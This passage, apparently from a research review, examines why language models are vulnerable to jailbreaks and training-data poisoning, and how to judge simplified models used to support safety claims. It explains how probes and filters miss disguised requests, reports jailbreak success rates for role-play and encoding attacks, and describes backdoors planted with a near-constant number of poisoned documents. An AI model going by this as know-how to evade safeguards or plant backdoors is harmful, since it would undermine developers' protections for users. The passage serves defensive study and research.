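The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine the scores of individual tokens differently. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.88, which hides the harmful part. A moving average over a few tokens would still detect it. The linear signal was therefore present in most of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, but also in many harmless discussions of security. The attention probe, which uses nonlinear features and learns which tokens to emphasize, separated the two much better but still missed many disguised requests.

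Linear probes can nevertheless be useful in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes were about as robust to a fixed set of jailbreaks as small language models trained as classifiers, and required almost no extra computation. The probes also detected different signals, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's system uses a linear probe to screen all conversations and a combination of both kinds of classifier to check the suspicious ones, so the linear probe alone can't account for the system's strong results against human testers.

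Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a nonlinear probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They replayed recorded attacks on Beam, a model from Reflection AI, by an outside company's automated attacker. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors had at least one undetected success, and the attacker had received no feedback from the probe.

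In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The highest-scoring attacked prompt was still well below the probe's threshold. A second probe, on an earlier layer, was largely a topic detector, since it separated two sets of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe is a linear classifier, so the argument about small changes adding up applies to the probe whether or not it applies to refusal.

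*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicted vulnerability without using activations. It compared the answers of 82 models to the same prompts and placed models with similar answers close together. A new model's attack success rate should then resemble its neighbors'. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25.

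The attack success rate measured directly on the 50 prompts received 84% of the weight in that forecast. A model's position alone gave 0.87 and was most useful with five prompts or fewer. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so vulnerability seems to be correlated with a model's general style of answering. The forecasts were tested on new models but not on new kinds of attack, and they don't show whether any model's boundary is flat.

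### Overlapping features

Storing concepts, or features, as directions may itself make a model vulnerable through superposition, the overlap that occurs when there are more features than dimensions. If feature i has activity aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, then measuring feature j along its own direction gives:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features

Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, some positively and some negatively. If an ordinary input activates five of them at strength 1, the feature's reading typically changes by only about 0.1. An attacker who shifts all 100 by 0.2, each in the more damaging direction, changes it by 1. The attack on a linear classifier uses the same arithmetic, and superposition may explain where the many small weights come from.

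*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured vulnerability to adversarial examples in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, experimented on small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable and, in the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition. The amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability, which also dropped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

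Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, an image classifier, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. The autoencoder worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, which indirectly suggests that their features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change this overlap, called superposition, directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the classifier more robust.

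Stevinson and colleagues obtained a more precise result in small linear networks where they knew how the features overlapped. They calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps, and an automated search found nearly the same attack (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). The success rate of attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. Attacks on image transformers with a deliberately narrowed layer also had the predicted structure. The work shows that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but networks without it can also be vulnerable.

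Neither study tested language models, but the explanation probably applies to them to some extent, since Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. A direct test would measure whether successful jailbreaks activate many unrelated features that overlap with those for refusal, and whether models with similar overlaps share more jailbreaks.

### Where the linear argument holds

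A typed jailbreak has to produce certain activations, which then lead the model to refuse or answer. The evidence for linearity is mostly about the second step. Changing the activations along any of several directions shifts a model toward or away from refusing, as it would if the boundary between refusing and answering were roughly flat in the region researchers have explored. In that region, such a change can reverse the decision, which is the theory's basic prediction.

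The first step passes through many nonlinear layers, and different techniques produce different patterns of activations. The original argument assumed that changes to the input add up linearly, and these experiments don't show that changes to text do. Biroli's barrier model, which also assumes a flat boundary, is less affected because its forecasts depend on how success chances vary across requests, not on the direction an attack takes. But a developer who monitors or strengthens a single refusal direction has no good reason to expect protection against a new technique until someone has tested the defense against it.

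## Attacks outside the theories' assumptions about the attacker

In most of the proofs, the attacker makes a small change, within a fixed limit, to a single input and wins if the model gives a clearly wrong answer. People who attack chatbots are not bound by these conditions. They can spread a request over several messages or split it into questions that are harmless one at a time. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it. Rando and colleagues note that fine-tuning would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be wrong. Against a language model it is a serious attack, because the attacker wants particular knowledge from the model and may not care if its other abilities suffer. Some attackers plant text where developers collect training data and never write to the model.

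### Competing goals and uneven training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of jailbreaks that the proofs about classifiers leave out: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Objectives compete because developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, had a training objective of roughly this form:

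objective = reward for good answers − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against the model's training to follow instructions or to continue text in a likely way. The model may then answer the request even though it recognizes it for what it is. In the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the attacked input looks like a natural input from another class.

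Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 25% of them when given instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none, so the effect came from what the instructions asked for and not merely from the extra text.

Mismatched generalization occurs when pretraining gives a model abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 had learned to read a common text encoding, and in one test that used the encoding, it answered 34% of the harmful requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the request. Role-play attacks showed the opposite trend. The most successful one worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. A more capable model can therefore lose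 some weaknesses and gain others, which a single curve of robustness against size would not show.

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude and at least one worked on GPT-4. The researchers also tested 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

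Two proposed causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and safety training that fails to generalize, helped Wei and colleagues design new attacks that worked. The causes therefore correctly predicted that certain weaknesses existed, but they are also broad enough to explain almost any jailbreak afterward. Probes of a model's internal activity offer a way to tell the two causes apart. If objectives compete, a probe should still detect that the model represents the request as harmful while answering it. If safety training doesn't generalize to the request, that representation may be absent. Researchers have found the first pattern in some jailbreaks, but nobody has sorted a large collection of attacks this way.

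### Whether mismatched generalization is distribution shift

Wei and colleagues describe the inputs as outside the distribution of the safety training data but within the scope of pretraining. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by classifying attacks by the domains of language that a model's training covers.

The usual theories of distribution shift, however, follow one ability, which gets worse as the data change. A harmful answer depends on two:

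chance of a harmful answer = chance of understanding the request × chance of not refusing it once understood

Suppose a model understands 5% of harmful requests in some unusual format and refuses none of them. It gives harmful answers 5% of the time. A model that understands 90% and refuses half of those gives harmful answers 45% of the time, even though it both understands and refuses more requests after the shift to that format. The danger arises when a model understands more harmful requests than it refuses, and a test of ordinary accuracy after the shift would miss it.

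Broader safety training should reduce mismatched generalization, as broader data usually helps with distribution shift. But Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models won't resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is in the objective itself.

Even broader safety training may not cover combined attacks well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination lies further from anything in its safety training. Thirty techniques form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, so a developer could hardly train against each combination separately.

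### What filters change

Companies usually combine a chatbot's language model with filters that check requests and answers, and they may also watch for suspicious accounts. Wei and colleagues argued that such safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter can't flag a request it can't decode. Anthropic's newer classifiers partly avoid this problem by using the model's internal activity, which can reflect what the model has decoded.

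Filters have worked better for text than similar methods did for images. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, attribute this to the meaning in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A filter can check a chatbot's answer for harmful content, but it can't tell from an image classifier's label alone whether the label is correct.

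Some theories can accommodate a filter fairly easily. If the language model gives a harmful answer with probability p and the filter independently misses it with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability pq. In Biroli's model of repeated attempts, each request has a barrier equal to −log p, so the filter adds −log q to every barrier. A filter that misses 1% of harmful answers adds 4.6, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts. The two failures are probably not independent, though, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both the language model and the filter. A company that closes suspicious accounts may also prevent the long series of attempts that Biroli's model assumes.

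Filters also widen the gap between the systems people use and the ones on which researchers test theories. The main tests of the theories about regression, attack length and barriers used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none included a company's full set of safeguards. Improving a filter makes a product harder to attack without changing the model's parameters, training data or Lipschitz constant. A theory stated in those terms could not have predicted the fortyfold rise in expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute measured between two models, if safeguards outside the model produced much of it. Outsiders often can't check whether they did, because companies update their systems without notice and, as Rando and colleagues point out, don't reveal which component stopped an attack.

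### Whether researchers should study simpler problems

Rando and colleagues think these difficulties threaten the whole field. After a decade of work, researchers still have not solved the problem of small pixel changes, and they have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Evaluation is harder, for example, because an attack that gets a harmful answer from the model can also make the judge count that answer as safe. A defense that filters answers with the same judge will get a perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through.

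Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmarks mix up robustness with developers' policies. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer has trained its models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a different policy rather than a weakness under attack.

Both papers recommend more work on narrow problems with measurable outcomes. Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, fine-tuning a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Because the evaluators know a successful input exists, a failed attack shows the search was too weak. With an ordinary chatbot, a failed attack could also mean that the model is robust.

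Schwinn and colleagues set out several good arguments on the other side. Image defenses that withstood small pixel changes sometimes failed against a simple change of color. People found, without using automated attacks, that changing the tense or tone of a request got past most leading language models of the time. Researchers who worked only on narrow tasks would probably have missed this. Rando and colleagues also describe the view that the field is at last tackling real security problems, and that robustness to small changes was only ever a necessary condition for security. They answer that researchers who can't solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one.

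Narrow tasks seem well suited to testing whether an attack algorithm has improved, but much less suited to showing that a chatbot is safe. The hidden-key task would expose a weak search, but it would not have exposed the weakness to changes of tense, because that came from a gap in safety training that the model in that task doesn't have.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, often to plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger. Theorists have usually measured the attacker's strength by the fraction of the data they control, and early work on language models did the same. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoors, describes a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data let three of four kinds of attack survive later safety training. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens,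 0.1% is 260 million tokens. If the attacker needs a fixed fraction, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained every combination three times. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is harmless but easy to measure during pretraining.

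The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Models of all sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted this formula:

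attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

The formula implies that an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 for 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit as well.

### Why the number can matter more than the fraction

A linear model with one extra feature shows how this can happen. Let the score be w · x + vt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model has learned to score a certain kind of input +1. The attacker adds k examples of this kind, each with the trigger and the label −1. Fitting them exactly would require v = −2.

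Training minimizes the total squared error plus a ridge penalty, λv². Assume that the n clean examples hold w in place, and let τ² be the variance of the trigger feature in the clean data, where it averages zero and has nothing to do with the label. Then:

v = −2k/(k + λ + nτ²)

The trigger reverses the model's answer if v is below −1, which requires k > λ + nτ². With λ = 100, the attacker needs just over these numbers of poisoned examples:

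| Clean examples | Trigger feature always zero in clean data | Trigger feature varies in clean data (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10,100 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1,000,100 |

Adding clean examples doesn't dilute the poison if the trigger never occurs in clean data, because those examples carry no information about v. But if the feature varies even slightly in clean data, every clean example pulls v back toward zero, so the attacker must poison a roughly fixed fraction of the data, here about 1%.

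The result also depends on whether developers add the penalty to the total error or the average error. If they add it to the average, the penalty effectively grows with n, so the fraction matters even for a trigger that never occurs in clean data.

Theorists had reached a similar conclusion before the experiments. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proof about linear classifiers whose clean data leave some directions unused. The number of poisoned examples the attack requires depends on the dimension and the tolerated error, not on the amount of clean data, although it can be very large.

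Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. If clean inputs have length at most R and a cosine similarity of at most s with the poisoned one, its length r must satisfy:

r > ½ × (nsR + √(n²s²R² + 4/C))

C is the weight that training gives to errors. With 10,000 clean examples, R = 1, s = 0.1 and C = 1, the poisoned input has to be about 1,000 times as long as any clean one. If there is no overlap, a length just above 1 is enough for any n. On real datasets, inputs much shorter than the bound requires worked. But a text can't contain a phrase 1,000 times stronger than normal, so someone attacking a language model would probably have to repeat the trigger in many documents.

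*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes triggers along directions in which clean data do vary. The trigger strength needed grows as one over the square root of the poisoned fraction for a linear classifier on Gaussian clouds, but only as one over the fourth root for a model that can learn a feature for the trigger. The paper presents this as a theoretical counterpart of the near-constant number of poisoned examples, but it explains only part of that finding. If clean data increase twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must become 4.5 times stronger in the linear model and 2.1 times stronger in the feature-learning model, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger stayed the same. The paper also states that triggers can be weaker along directions where clean data vary a lot, but its formula implies that they must be stronger,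 in agreement with the table above.

### Where the linear account fails

The linear model correctly predicts that clean data seen before the poison make little difference. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through. At the same learning rate, installing a backdoor that switched the output to German took about the same number of poisoned batches from each checkpoint.

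Its predictions about learning rates are less accurate. If each poisoned example moves v by a small step, a learning rate 16 times lower should require about 16 times as many examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number required rose from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5.

It wrongly predicts that the backdoor will last indefinitely through later clean training unless a penalty shrinks it, because clean examples never change v. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples nearly removed it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences also deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. In a real network, the weights that respond to a trigger also process other text, so ordinary training can change them.

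Some backdoors survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that an AI agent would run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. They then trained the models on clean safety and agent data. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so neither the amount nor the fraction of poison explains the difference. The poison came to about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the corpus was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens.

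More clean data can help the attacker, which is impossible under the linear formula. In one model in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a backdoor's peak success rate averaged 42.7% with 3,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000. With 2,500 in a training set of 100,000, it reached 92.0%, though in a single run. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

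The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that required several phrases to appear together. With ten phrases, 10,000 examples were too few in most runs. A near-constant number for one simple backdoor therefore doesn't mean that 250 documents are enough for every behavior.

The poisoned fraction remains the natural measure if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text without any trigger and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law in the poisoned fraction. Clean examples compete with the poison in this setting because both affect the same predictions. The paper proves that in a smooth enough theory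 the damage would grow as the square of the fraction. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the paper explains with a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal.

A developer can't count on a larger corpus to dilute the poison in a backdoor attack, and the usual data filters offer little help. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published sets of poisoned data and their clean counterparts through filters that developers use to select training text. The shares of poisoned and clean data that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. One quality classifier kept 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of poisoned text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

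## How to judge whether a simplified model supports a safety claim

The linear model of backdoors correctly predicted that adding clean data may not dilute the effect of poisoned data, but it wrongly predicted that a backdoor would survive further training on clean data. Many simplified models of robustness have a similarly mixed record, and developers often have to decide which of their conclusions to rely on before anyone has tested them. Population biologists faced the same problem in the 1960s, and philosophers of science have argued about their solution ever since.

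### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore had to simplify, giving up some generality, realism or precision. Levins proposed studying the same question with several models that make different simplifications. If the models all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," Levins wrote. Philosophers call this method robustness analysis, where "robustness" describes a conclusion and not a language model.

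Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a model of predators and prey. In its simplest form, the average populations are:

prey = m/(ab), predators = r/a

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators. If a pesticide that harms both species lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the prey increase to 700 and the predators fall to 80.

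This result still holds under the more realistic assumption that the environment can support only 2,000 prey. The pesticide then raises the prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the predators from 75 to 52. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but these cycles die out once the limit on prey is included.

When several models share a result, Weisberg recommends identifying the structure that produces it, working out what that structure corresponds to in the world, and looking for conditions under which the structure would not produce the result. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present, but someone still has to show that it is present.

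Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among false models is not evidence, because it may come from something the models share. Levins had already described such a case. Two population models both implied that species with a higher growth rate r have smaller average populations, because both unintentionally made overcrowded populations crash faster when r was higher. Adding deaths from predation at a rate p to one of the models reverses the result. The equilibrium population becomes K(1 − p/r), where K is the largest population the environment can support. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.2, doubling r from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the population from 500 to 750.

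According to *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023), philosophers now generally agree that robustness analysis alone can't establish a fact about the world. The paper also describes a more limited defense of the method by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni. They argue that replacing one unrealistic assumption with another can show that a result doesn't depend on the first, which makes the result more credible if there is separate evidence for the model's central assumptions.

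Wolf et al. and Arora et al. both used mixture theories of jailbreaks to conclude that making a bad behavior rarer only slightly delays its return. Both assumed that every example adds the same amount of evidence, so their agreement was weak support for that conclusion. Bigelow et al. learned more by changing the assumption.

### What a toy model can explain

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the Sun and one planet leaves out the other planets, but physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to add them and calculate their effect. Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation does not belong to such a theory. Two groups live on a checkerboard, and households move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbors belong to their own group. The board soon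 becomes segregated. The model explains how segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but it does not explain why Chicago is segregated.

Most simplified models of robustness, like Schelling's model of segregation, explain how something might happen. They can show how a jailbreak might work, but researchers need other evidence that jailbreaks do work that way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes theoretical understanding as far behind the engineering. Nobody has a general theory for calculating how much a simplified model's results would change with softmax or a real vocabulary. The linearized network is a partial exception, because researchers can compare it directly with the network it approximates.

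A model can differ greatly from its subject and still be useful. In *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?*, Sullivan (2023) argues that the machine learning models scientists use are like toy models. For example, a classifier that detects skin cancer can be informative even though it works from resized images and doesn't represent how tumors grow. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2019) argued that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject, not the model's complexity. The same applies to experiments that use small open language models in place of the much larger systems that companies sell.

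AI researchers disagree about how useful toy models are, and Simon and colleagues give an example of one that helped in practice. Trying many learning rates on a very large network takes too much compute, so developers look for the best rate on a small one. But with ordinary settings, the best rate falls as the network gets wider. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to adjust the learning rate and starting weights with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same as the network grows. Developers can then choose that setting on a narrow network and use it on a wide one, although the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

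That success involved average behavior and no attacker. Some interpretability researchers complain, fairly, that people who come to AI safety through abstract arguments build elegant theories around toy models and never check them on real ones. But testing real models doesn't remove the need for theory. A system that had only memorized safe answers to the test prompts would pass, and could still behave dangerously on any other prompt. Applying test results to new prompts requires assumptions, and a simplified model's assumptions are at least explicit.

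### Six tests

Before using a simplified model to support a safety claim, a developer can check the following:

1. Every symbol corresponds to something measurable. Otherwise, nobody can show that the claim is wrong, and its supporters can choose a convenient meaning for ε or d after seeing the results.
2. The claim comes with a list of false assumptions and the direction of the error each one causes. Linearized networks, for instance, often overestimate how much data a real network needs, so a developer who relies on them will tend to collect too much. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, objects that idealized models don't separate neatly into accurate and inaccurate parts. Two assumptions might also be harmless separately but misleading together. The list is still useful if it marks unknown directions as unknown and researchers also try changing several assumptions at once.
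3. Nobody treats a bound as an estimate. If a theorem guarantees an error of at most 40%, the real error could be 1%, and a change that halves the guarantee might not reduce the error at all. The square-root rule for attack length came from a bound of this kind.
4. The model predicts better than a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change". Otherwise, the baseline would serve a developer just as well.
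5. The model predicts results outside the range of data, and for attacks other than the one, used to fit it. Two curves that nearly coincide for 100 attempts can differ more than tenfold after 10,000, and attackers can change their methods.
6. Researchers find the predicted mechanism in the real system, as well as the predicted output. GPT-2-style transformers had the weakness that the linear theory predicted, but attacks calculated from that theory couldn't control their answers. Looking for a mechanism can also go wrong, because the tools for explaining a model's decisions make simplifications of their own. *SIDEs* (2024) concludes that the simplifications in several leading tools fail.

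Few of the theories about language models pass every test. How much that matters depends on whether someone is using the theory to warn of a vulnerability or to argue that a model is safe.

### Why warnings need less evidence than reassurances

One working attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe requires ruling out every attack. A theorem can rule out only the attacks available to the attacker it assumes.

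Suppose a theorem covers an attacker who can add up to 20 tokens to a request. Real attackers can also reword the request or spread it over several messages. If the theorem correctly shows that some 20-token string defeats the system, these extra options don't make the system safer. But if it shows that no such string works, the system may still fail against a reworded request.

An unnecessary warning may delay a release by a few weeks, but a false reassurance may lead a company to release the weights of a dangerous system, which it can never take back. A crude proof that an attack exists can therefore justify more testing or another safeguard, even if it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk.

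Crude warnings can do harm, though, particularly warnings that no defense can work. A proof that defense is impossible may leave out some of the defender's options, just as a proof of safety may leave out some attacks. A developer who took Wolf and colleagues' theorem as proof that training against long prompts was pointless would not have tried the kind of training that later worked for Ackerman and Panickssery.

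Proving that an attack exists also doesn't show that anyone can find it. Every file encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that opens it, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so guessing is hopeless. A defense can also be worthwhile without being perfect. If it would reduce successful attacks from 400 a month to 40, a proof that some attacks will always succeed is no reason to abandon it.

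This objection limits when a warning can be held to a lower standard than a reassurance. A warning based on a crude model is a good reason to be careful, but a developer should hold it to the same standard as a reassurance before abandoning a defense because of it.

### Auditing a warning

Suppose a consultant tests a company's filter by making 200 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Of the 20,000 attempts, 60 (0.3%) succeed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the chance that 1,000 attempts at a request all fail is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The consultant warns that the filter will fail on 95% of harmful requests within 1,000 attempts.

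Attempts are easy to count, but successes are harder to measure. A judge that wrongly flags 0.3% of safe answers would record about 60 successes even if the filter never failed, so someone should read all 60 flagged answers. Suppose they are all harmful.

The forecast also relies on several doubtful assumptions:

| Assumption | Likely error in the forecast if it is false |
|---|---|
| All requests are equally difficult | Too high |
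| The company never closes a suspicious account | Too high |
| The attacker learns nothing from failed attempts | Too low |
| The judge catches every harmful answer | Too low |

Because the errors go in both directions, the 95% figure is only an estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve, not a minimum or a maximum.

The consultant can check the method by using the first 50 attempts per request to predict the result after 200. Suppose 15 of those first 5,000 attempts succeeded, on 10 different requests. That is again a rate of 0.3%, which implies that 45 requests will succeed at least once within 200 attempts. The actual number is 20. A baseline forecast that no more requests will succeed gives 10, which is much closer to 20 than 45 is, so the consultant's model does worse than the baseline.

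The mistake was to assume that every request had the same chance of success. The successes arrived at a steady rate, with a quarter of them in the first quarter of the attempts, as they should if each request's chance is fixed. But equal chances would have spread the 60 successes over about 45 requests, and they came from only 20, so some requests must be much easier than others. A Beta distribution fitted to both figures predicts that about 34% of requests will succeed within 1,000 attempts. The consultant would still need to check this forecast with more attempts and another kind of attack.

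The company should reject the 95% figure but take the warning seriously, since a fifth of the requests have already succeeded. The 95% forecast makes the filter look almost useless, but under the 34% forecast it withstands 1,000 attempts on about two-thirds of requests, so it is worth keeping and combining with a limit on attempts per account.

### Auditing a reassurance

Suppose a company announces, "Our new model has four times the capacity, so it tolerates twice the perturbation," and cites theories in which robustness grows with the square root of capacity. The old model has 8 billion parameters and the new one has 32 billion. The company trained the new model on four times as much text, and both models have attention heads of dimension 128.

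The prediction depends on what "capacity" means:

| Meaning of capacity | Change | Predicted tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of an attention head, as in *Bigger Is Safer* | None | Same |
| Parameters relative to training data, as in the universal law of robustness | None | Same |
| Parameters alone | Four times as many | Doubled |

Only the last meaning gives the advertised result, and it doesn't account for the extra training data. "Perturbation" is unclear too. The company defines tolerance as the number of added tokens at which an attack succeeds 5% of the time, but neither theory uses that quantity.

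Several assumptions are also doubtful. Language models generally don't fit their pretraining text closely enough for the universal law to apply, and nobody knows whether this makes the new model look safer or less safe than it is. If text lacks the statistical property behind the strong form of the law, extra parameters may help less than the company thinks. Both theories also assume attackers are more limited than real ones are. All the errors whose direction is known make the new model look safer than it is.

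The company has also treated a bound as an estimate. Quadrupling the number of parameters while keeping the training data the same would halve the universal law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, say from 10 to 5. But the actual constant could be 30 in both the old model and the new one, in which case the new model would be no more robust.

Suppose the company then measures a tolerance of 20 tokens for the old model and 24 for the new one. Its theory predicted 40 for the new model, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. When attackers reword the requests instead of adding tokens, both models fail on 30% of them, so the small improvement doesn't extend to this other attack.

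The company can also test the mechanism. If the new model were twice as smooth as the old one, a small change to the numbers that represent a prompt should move its internal refusal signal half as far, relative to the usual gap between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the signal moves 95% as far. That would suggest the new model is only slightly smoother, and the four extra tokens might instead come from its training, which included twice as many refusal examples. To change one feature at a time, as Liu advises, the company could train models of both sizes on the same refusal examples and measure them again.

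For now, the company can claim only that tolerance of one attack rose from 20 tokens to 24. If it had risen to 40, the company could have claimed that tolerance of that attack had doubled, but it would still have had no evidence of better protection against rewording.
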